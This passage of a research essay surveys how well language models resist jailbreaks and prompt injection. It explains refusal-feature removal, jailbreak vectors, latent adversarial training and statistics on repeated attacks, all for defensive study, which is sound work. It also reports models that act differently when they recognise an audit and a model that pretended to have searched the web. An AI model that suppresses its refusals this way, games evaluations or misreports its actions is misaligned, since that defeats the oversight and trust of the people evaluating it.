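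The two methods that adapt to refusals produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5. Adapting may matter less than these percentages make it seem, because about half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first step, when the attacker had little or no feedback to learn from. A newly written prompt was probably enough in those cases.

These results resemble the removal of a hum. The disguises are recurring failures because they are well known and always change a request in the same way, and they have almost stopped working. Persuasion and tree search are also well known, but they word each request differently, so most of their successes are probably variants. In the notation used for the bookshop, $r_k$ is close to zero and $s_k$ is several percent.

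However, training on old jailbreaks may be only part of the reason disguises fail, because a more capable model may recognise a harmful request written in code even without that training. As in the Gemini comparison, there was no copy of the model without the training to check this against.

Some of Fable 5's advantage also comes from not answering. It replied to 56% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree searches that drew a reply, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. But among the persuasion attempts that drew a reply, only 0.7% succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 3.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study does not measure over-refusal.

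The rates also depend heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. For persuasion and tree search together, Opus 4.8's rate is 5.8% under the four-judge rule, but it would be 10.4% if one judge were enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its lead over the other two models is more reliable than any single percentage.

Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but did worse. Persuasion worked 18 times as often against it, though some of the increase may be due to Franco's switch to a newer attacking model. On child safety, however, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A developer can evidently strengthen a model against one kind of request while it becomes weaker against others.

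The models also have different weak points, which an average over all subjects would hide. Requests for help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Requests involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Given the large change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the earlier rates are a poor guide to Fable 5.2 and an even poorer one to the newest models from other companies, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

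### Explanations for the falling rates

If attacks on new models fail more often, developers may have taught the models something general about resisting attacks, but several other changes could also lower the attacks' success rate.

Greater capability is one possible explanation, since a better model may be better at telling whose instructions to follow. But it cannot be the main explanation for Anthropic's browser results, because attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and only 5.9% of the time against the earlier Mythos Preview. Differences in training between the two models probably matter more, but Anthropic, like Google, gives no results for an untrained copy.

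Safeguards are easier to assess because a developer can add them to an unchanged model. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks in its earlier browser test succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. Since the model stayed the same, nearly all of the drop came from the improved safeguards.

Long-term trends are hard to interpret because the tests change. The 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 both come from Anthropic's browser tests, but the later test was much harder, so the higher rate does not mean Opus 4.8 was weaker. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its injection tests for this reason, and Anthropic stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark.

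On that older benchmark, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 9.6% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two figures may not cover the same attacks, because Anthropic had previously included some in which the user was the attacker. If they are even roughly comparable, models improved greatly on these attacks in a few months, and the benchmark had little left to measure.

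A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its models' general behaviour in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected what it did. An agent that suspects a test might look harder for planted instructions than it would in ordinary use, but the audits did not measure this. cheema also notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how such awareness changes behaviour.

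Anthropic kept all 129 browser scenarios out of training, yet the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Unless the fall came entirely from other improvements in the model, training must have stopped at least some variants that were not near-copies of its examples.

New classes of attack may also have become less successful, as OpenAI's results with unfamiliar attackers suggest, but this is harder to tell because neither company sorts the successful attacks by kind. The attacks that still worked against Opus 5 in 11 browser scenarios might all use the same trick, or a different one in each scenario.

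## Training that does not need examples of the attack

Jailbreaks that look very different to a person, such as a role-play story and a string of gibberish, might work by making the same change inside the model. This would be the reverse of the rings in Go, which looked alike to a person but were different to the network. A developer could then train the model to withstand that change, which would also protect it against attacks that nobody has invented yet. In that case, AI failures would not behave like noise, because learning to cancel a hum does not make a controller better at cancelling a hiss.

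The change would be in the model's activations. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A language model has a separate list of activations for each word or part of a word in the text.

### Attacking the activations

Ordinary adversarial training alters the input, such as an image's pixels. Latent adversarial training alters the activations of one layer instead. Earlier researchers had mostly used it against small changes to images. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether it also protects against failures that developers did not foresee. If *f* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and *g* is the rest, the aim is

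$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where θ covers the weights of both parts and ε limits the size of the change δ. The formula differs from that of Mądry and colleagues only in the position of δ.

In principle, this training can cover attacks that nobody has seen. Suppose an attacker replaces the input *x* with some other input *x*′. If the replacement changes the activations by at most ε, then

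$$L\big(g(f(x')),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

because *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) is one of the changes that the training allows for. It makes no difference what *x*′ looks like. The search is also easier than a search through text, since activations, like pixels, can change by small amounts. However, nobody knows in advance whether a future attack will stay within ε, and the search may miss the worst change. Some altered activations are also ones that no real input would produce, so part of the training may prepare the network for attacks that cannot happen.

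Casper and colleagues tested the method on images and text. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a particular failure, in each network. For example, a certain patch in an image made the network give a wrong label. They then trained each network further on data without triggers, using either ordinary or latent adversarial training, and measured how well it resisted the trojans and some unfamiliar attacks.

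In the image experiments, latent training gave all the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Against 18 attack methods absent from the training, it improved the overall trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the networks saved during ordinary adversarial training resisted these attacks less well than the network had before that training. This corresponds to the case in the invented bookshop figures where training enlarges the unseen part.

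The benefits for text were smaller and less consistent. In a program that recognises descriptions of injuries, latent training had an advantage of about 1% over ordinary adversarial training. In a language model, it removed trojans better than ordinary training with one dataset and worse with another. Some settings of each method made the model more susceptible to its trojans.

The unfamiliar text attacks were a fixed set that people had written for an earlier study. Casper and colleagues also chose the 18 image attacks in advance and did not test jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues adapted the method to chatbots in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Their version searches for a change in the activations that makes the model give a particular harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse despite that change.

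### Removing the refusal feature

Searching for the worst change takes a lot of computing. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, used a shortcut based on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who had found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations. To find this direction, we average the activations *h* over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

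$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Yu and colleagues call *r* the refusal feature. A request for bomb-making instructions produces activations with a large component along *r*, and a request for a cake recipe produces a small one.

They then tested whether jailbreaks work by reducing this component. They used four kinds: GCG and AutoDAN, which are programs that search for effective text; PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request; and templates written by people. All four shifted the activations away from *r* far more than chance would explain. The researchers took jailbreaks that had worked and restored the component to its usual value for harmful requests, and almost all of the jailbreaks failed.

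Refusal-feature training makes the same change that the jailbreaks make. While the model reads a harmful request, the procedure often removes the component along *r*:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is *r* scaled to length 1. The model has to refuse anyway, so it must learn to recognise harm from other signs. The training shifts the activations, so the procedure recalculates *r* every four steps. Because it never searches for an attack, it needs about a tenth as much computing as latent adversarial training.

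The table gives attack success rates. "Refusal training" means training on the same requests without removing *r*. The last column is for a direct attack on the activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Removal of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
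| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| Refusal-feature training | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| Refusal-feature training | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
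| Refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Refusal-feature training | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

The refusal-training rows are the kind of control that the Gemini study lacked. Refusal training hardly reduced GCG's success, while removing *r* during training cut it to between 12% and 17%. For human-written templates, refusal training alone accounted for most of the reduction. It lowered their success against Mistral from 72.9% to 15.3%, and removing *r* made no further difference for Gemma.

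Refusal-feature training changed over-refusal little in Llama and Gemma. Mistral's answer rate on a set of harmless but risky-sounding requests fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. The training data included other requests from the same collection as the test requests, which probably made this test easier.

The human-written templates were a fixed set. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN adapted to the trained models by searching for prompts that worked on them, but only within their usual methods. None of them searched specifically for prompts that succeed without lowering the refusal feature. Even so, GCG found some prompts that worked, often by making Llama switch to Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated *r* from ordinary English requests, and they recommend using more varied ones. The method's protection still depends on the examples used to find the feature, although none of these need to be attacks.

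### Simulating jailbreaks without a known direction

Removing one known direction can only imitate attacks that use that direction. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a method that looks for other attacks and needs no examples of jailbreaks. It starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and searches for changes to the activations that would jailbreak the model. A small added mechanism learns to push the changed activations back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests largely unaffected.

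A search of this kind needs an objective. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a write-up from a 2024 research programme, describes a method that adds a vector to an early layer and adjusts it to change later activations as much as possible. Using only one prompt, this method found vectors that produced various behaviours, including some that overrode the model's safety training.

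With the 2026 steering mechanism, attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six established jailbreak families. The abstract mentions no attacker that adapted to the mechanism, so the figure is evidence only about a fixed list of attacks.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods prepare a model for too narrow a range of failures. Latent adversarial training often aims for a fixed harmful answer, and removing the refusal feature tends to make the model simply comply. Real jailbreaks can also make a model play a role, write code or answer in another language.

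Their method therefore searches for several changes at once. Each change to an early layer shifts the activations in a deeper layer by some amount $c_k$, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. The search puts these shifts side by side in a matrix *C* and maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which satisfies

$$\|C\|_{*} \;\le\; \sum_k \|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only if the shifts are all at right angles to one another. For instance, two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 at right angles, but only 1.41 if they point the same way. The search therefore favours shifts that are large and different from one another. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these shifts and to answer harmless requests as before.

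Chen and colleagues tested three small models against seven attack methods and report substantially better resistance to jailbreaks, without excessive refusals. Some of the attacks use feedback to improve their prompts, but all seven are older than the defence, so none was designed to get around it.

### Fifteen plainly harmful requests

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, ran a more direct test of whether a defence needs to see jailbreaks at all. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads, the parts that carry information between words. It multiplies each selected head's output by

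$$\alpha = \exp\left[\ln 5\cdot\tanh\left(\frac{q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right]$$

where *q* is a list of *d* numbers that the head computes from the text, and *w* and *b* are learned. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the method can make a head's output up to five times stronger or weaker. Training also chooses which fifth of the heads to adjust.

The researchers used only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They trained the model to give its usual refusal to the harmful prompts and its usual answer to the harmless ones. In the main version, the harmful prompts were a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Other versions each used only one of these types. The table gives averages over five models, each tested on 2,115 harmful prompts. Over-refusal is how often the model refused harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to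 shoot a goal in football.

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests alone worked as well as training on the mixture. The difference of 0.14 percentage points is no larger than the variation between training runs, since retraining the main version gave an average of 96.74%. With plain requests alone, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 28.8% to 3.6%. The original models already refused most plain requests, so the training probably strengthened that response without teaching them much about jailbreaks.

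A high rejection rate means little without the other two columns. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 prompts achieved a rejection rate of 96.14%, but the resulting models answered only about a quarter of ordinary requests.

The test prompts were also less varied than their nine categories suggest. One category consists of plain harmful requests, and six come from GCG and similar programs. No category is devoted to codes or foreign languages. The original models' safety training may also have included some jailbreaks.

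Those results come from fixed prompts. Obidov and colleagues also let GCG and PAIR adapt to models defended with the version trained on plain requests. The attack success rates, averaged over the five models, were:

| Attack | Original models | Defended, fixed prompts | Defended, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

As with Gemini, testing with fixed prompts made the defence look stronger than it was. Adaptive attacks succeeded two and a half to three times as often as fixed prompts, although still much less often than against the original models. The protection also varied, and on Llama 3.1 the defence reduced PAIR's success rate only from 28.5% to 21.7%.

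### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

These defences should work on unfamiliar jailbreaks if most jailbreaks change the activations in the same way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found signs that most jailbreaks do. For each type of jailbreak, they measured how adding it to a request changed the model's activations, then averaged the change over 282 requests to get what they call a jailbreak vector.

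They then took jailbreaks that had worked and, while the model processed the prompt, subtracted these vectors, including ones from other types of jailbreak. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Even a vector made from GCG's gibberish stopped jailbreaks written in normal sentences.

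Part of the shared change seems to be that the model no longer represents the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction, which resembles Yu and colleagues' refusal feature, from the jailbreak vectors. Subtracting the vectors then blocked fewer jailbreaks. On three of the four models, 30% to 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded. On the fourth, MPT 7B, only 6.6% did, so the jailbreaks on that model seem to share some other change. The jailbreaks that reduced the harmfulness signal most were not always the most successful.

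However, the fact that one remedy stops two attacks does not prove that they have the same cause. Telling the bookshop's chatbot to refuse every question about a novel would stop both the false editor and the quiz, although the two tricks work differently. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may similarly push the model towards refusal regardless of how the attack worked. It can also damage other abilities; one model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 16 percentage points.

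Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the model. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small programs that predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on familiar types of attack. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training in turn. The probes often did worse than guessing on the missing method, and their average accuracy stayed below 70% on four of the five models. It was higher on the fifth, a Mistral model without specific safety training.

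The probes did find something that affects behaviour. When the researchers used the best type of probe to adjust the activations, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. But some attack methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could also do well on familiar attacks by recognising the method, which would not help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

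Both findings can be right because they concern different questions. Ball and colleagues measured what a jailbreak changes on average and whether reversing that change stops other jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues measured whether the same signs separate successful prompts from failed ones across methods. Suppose burglars enter the bookshop by different routes, but all have to switch off the same alarm. Switching it back on would stop them all, but knowing which windows are easy to break would not help predict who gets in through the roof.

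The similarity of the jailbreak vectors leaves room for both. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part *c* and a part $s_j$ specific to that type of jailbreak. If the specific parts all have the same length and are at right angles to *c* and to each other, the cosine similarity between any two vectors is

$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|s\|^2}$$

Ball and colleagues found average similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. In this simplified picture, the shared part accounts for about half to two-thirds of a vector's squared length. Reversing it could therefore stop many jailbreaks. A probe that relied on the parts specific to each type of jailbreak would fail on a new type. An attacker who adapts could look for prompts that depend less on the shared part, which may be why adaptive attacks on AttentionSwitch did better than fixed ones.

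Even if jailbreaks share a mechanism, a defence that targets it may not stop prompt injections. Whether an instruction to forward an email is harmful can depend on whether the user gave it or a stranger planted it, so a defence that strengthens the model's response to harmful requests may have nothing to detect. The bookshop's quiz has the same problem, because a model that doesn't know the shop's rule has no reason to treat a request for the murderer's name as harmful.

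## Estimating how often a new kind of failure will appear

A developer who has trained a model on every recorded failure still needs to know how many failures of other kinds to expect. The kinds of failure that appear exactly once in the record give a clue to how common these new kinds will be.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagined drawing animals at random and asked how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Applied to failures, his answer is

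$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \;\approx\; \frac{n_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of failures in the log and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. Good credited Alan Turing with the idea. The two had worked together on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

To see why the estimate works, pick a failure from the log at random and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other failure in the log was of the same kind, and the share of failures for which this is true is $n_1/N$. The algebra gives nearly the same answer. If kind *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of all failures, then

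$$\frac{E[n_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

The second sum has one more factor of $1-p_i$ because a new kind must be absent from all *N* earlier failures. This factor is almost 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add almost nothing to either sum, so the two sums are nearly equal. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

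Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds millions of random inputs to other software to see whether any make it crash. Böhme treated each path an input can take through the code as a species, and ran a fuzzer on an image library that many web browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

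The fuzzer had found no crashes, and Böhme counted any crash as a new species. The same figures are therefore estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash. They apply only to inputs that this fuzzer would generate.

### A log of a thousand failures

Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests and fails on 1,000 of them, and 30 kinds of failure appear only once each. The next failure then has a 3% chance of being of a kind not in the log. If requests continue as before, the next million will produce about 1,000 failures, including about 30 of new kinds, so *U* in the earlier notation is about 30 per million requests. Several of those 30 failures may be of the same kind, so there could be fewer than 30 new kinds.

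Now suppose the developer trains the chatbot on the log, and the training removes every kind in it and does nothing else.

| Failures in the next million requests | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds in the log | 970 | 0 |
| New kinds | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 |
| New kinds as a share of the total | 3% | 100% |

Total failures fall by 97%, and every failure that remains is new. As in the bookshop figures, the share of failures that are new rises even though new kinds are no more common than before. Even if the training removed only 99% of the known failures, about 10 of them would remain and new kinds would still make up three-quarters of the total. The rate to watch is the number of new-kind failures per million requests.

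A log of this size gives only a rough estimate of that rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds. With 95% confidence, the estimate is wrong by no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{N}}$$

For 1,000 failures this is 16 percentage points, which would allow up to about 190 new-kind failures per million requests. The error is usually much smaller than this worst case. Chance typically changes a count of 30 by five or six, so a developer would probably notice if the rate doubled but could easily miss a 20% rise.

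### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate, like the line between variants and new classes, depends on how finely people sort the failures, because dividing them into more kinds leaves more kinds with only one example. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) studied 5,001 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They had a language model describe the failures, then grouped similar descriptions into 538 kinds.

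They drew sessions at random from this collection, so they could calculate the true chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure. That chance started at about 15%, the share of sessions with any failure, because every kind is new at the start. It then fell slowly to below 10%. When it was 10%, two failures in three were still of new kinds. Fifteen per cent of 5,001 sessions is about 750 failures, sorted so finely that each kind had fewer than one and a half examples on average. This fine sorting probably explains much of the contrast with the invented log's 3%.

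A developer who checks the estimate after every session, and releases the system the first time it looks low, will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. To avoid this, Li and colleagues construct an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, which stays valid however often the developer checks. The method works like a series of bets that new kinds have become rare, in which the winnings grow only while sessions pass without one. They set the limit to hold with 95% confidence, and it stayed above the true chance throughout 97.3% of their simulated runs. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%.

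Future requests also have to resemble the logged ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method at OpenAI that relies on this resemblance. They took ChatGPT conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that changes in what users asked would have made the predicted rate of any known misbehaviour wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Differences between the test set-up and the real product caused larger errors. The worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

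That behaviour, "calculator hacking", was also the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their method would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in 0.003% or more of cases, and they found none.

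A rate of 0.003% is 30 per million, which is also the combined rate of all new kinds in the invented log. But those 30 failures could belong to 30 different kinds, each far too rare to reach the threshold. A search for new kinds can therefore find none even though new kinds, as a group, occur regularly. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million. The Good–Turing estimate includes such a failure in its total but gives it no extra weight for being catastrophic.

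Attackers are the users least likely to keep behaving as before. Fuzzing has a mild version of this problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that a fuzzer that learns from its earlier inputs becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs, and proposes estimators that allow for this. Chatbot attackers also react to the defence, as the bookshop customers did when they switched from the editor trick to the quiz. Nobody could have predicted that switch from logs collected before the training, because the editor trick was still working then.

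### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far real results can depart from this. In Anthropic's computer-use test with the automated attacker Shade, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 95% of scenarios within 15 attempts, and in practically all of them within 200.

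All the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of 1/14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. The attacker probably broke 11 of 14 scenarios here and never broke the other three. If so, those three must be harder to attack than average. All 600 attempts on them failed, so the chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.5%, compared with an average of about 23% in the other 11.

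*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The formula fitted each request separately, but for most models the average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests hardly ever got through. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts.

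To predict the success rate for many attempts, a tester therefore needs to know how the chance of success varies between targets. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates this variation from a few attempts per request, assuming the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The table compares three possibilities for Opus 4.6. The 17.8% and 78.6% are measured, and the other figures are calculated.

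| How the chance varies between scenarios | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in all 14 | 17.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero in three, equal in the other 11 | 17.8% | 77% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Spread along a beta distribution | 17.8% | 55% | 78.6% | 89% |

The last two rows both fit Anthropic's figures, but they imply different results for a more persistent attacker. A scenario that has resisted 200 attempts may be immune or just very resistant. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the scenario would survive 200 attempts about 82% of the time and 5,000 attempts less than 1% of the time. The attempts may also not be independent. If the attacker kept returning to one idea that could not work in those three scenarios, we would learn little more from 200 attempts than from a few.

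In the same test, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.5, but its rate for 200 attempts was also 78.6%. Each attempt was thus less likely to work against Opus 4.6, but a persistent attacker could still break as many scenarios. Anthropic's safeguards lowered Opus 4.6's rates to 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% for 200, and later models resist such attacks much better.

### Forecasting a failure that has not happened yet

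A developer may have in mind a particular failure that has never appeared in testing, such as the model giving instructions for making chlorine gas. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting how likely such a failure becomes when many more people use the model. The method works because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the instructions, and a tester can estimate that chance without waiting for the model to produce them.

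They measure this chance for every prompt in a small test and look at the highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the chance that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, they found that it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-b}$$

where *c* and *b* are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the instructions, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance. The logarithm has then shrunk by a sixth, and it shrinks by another sixth with every further tenfold increase in *n*. The forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is about 1 in 15,000, and for the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 3,000.

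Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, forecast size and model, 72% were that accurate, and the average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

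Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would elicit the keyword more than half the time.

Like the bookshop's check on draft answers, the method has to detect the failure but not the trick that causes it. It could not forecast a harm that the developer never thought to check for. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt.

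### A test that would answer the question

Measuring how training on known failures affects new kinds of failure requires comparing a model that received this training with one that did not. A developer could list every kind of failure recorded by a chosen date, then train one copy of a model on the listed failures and give a second copy the same amount of training on harmless material. Attackers who had no part in compiling the list would then attack both copies without knowing which was which. They would have the same budget of attempts, time and compute for each copy, because the Go experiments showed that results depend heavily on the attacker's compute.

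The comparison can be unfair even with equal budgets, because an attacker testing the untrained copy can succeed immediately with an old trick and stop there, so that copy would seem to have few new weaknesses. The developer could avoid this by paying one group of attackers for any success and another only for failures outside the list. The first group would behave more like real attackers, while the second would show how hard new kinds of failure are to find. If only the first group found more new failures after training, the training would have redirected attackers towards weaknesses the model already had. If both groups found more, the training would probably have weakened the model elsewhere.

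People who did not know which copy had failed would then sort the failures into recurring ones, variants and new classes, using rules written before the attacks began. They should repeat the sorting with a coarser and a finer list of classes to see whether the conclusion changes. If the hum-and-hiss comparison holds, both copies will produce new classes at the same rate per thousand attempts. A lower rate in the trained copy would mean that it had learned something more general than its examples.

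The test would have to be large. If attackers found 30 failures of new classes in each copy, the true ratio between the two rates could be from about 0.6 to 1.7. With 200 in each, the range would be about 0.8 to 1.2. Both ranges assume that the discoveries are independent, so fifty rewordings of one attacker's trick should count as one discovery.

The developer would also have to give both copies the same harmless tasks, to check whether the trained copy resisted attacks by refusing to work. To estimate the rate of new failures in ordinary use, the developer could run both copies on the same recent requests, as Williams and colleagues did with successive models, and count how many failures per million requests are not on the list.
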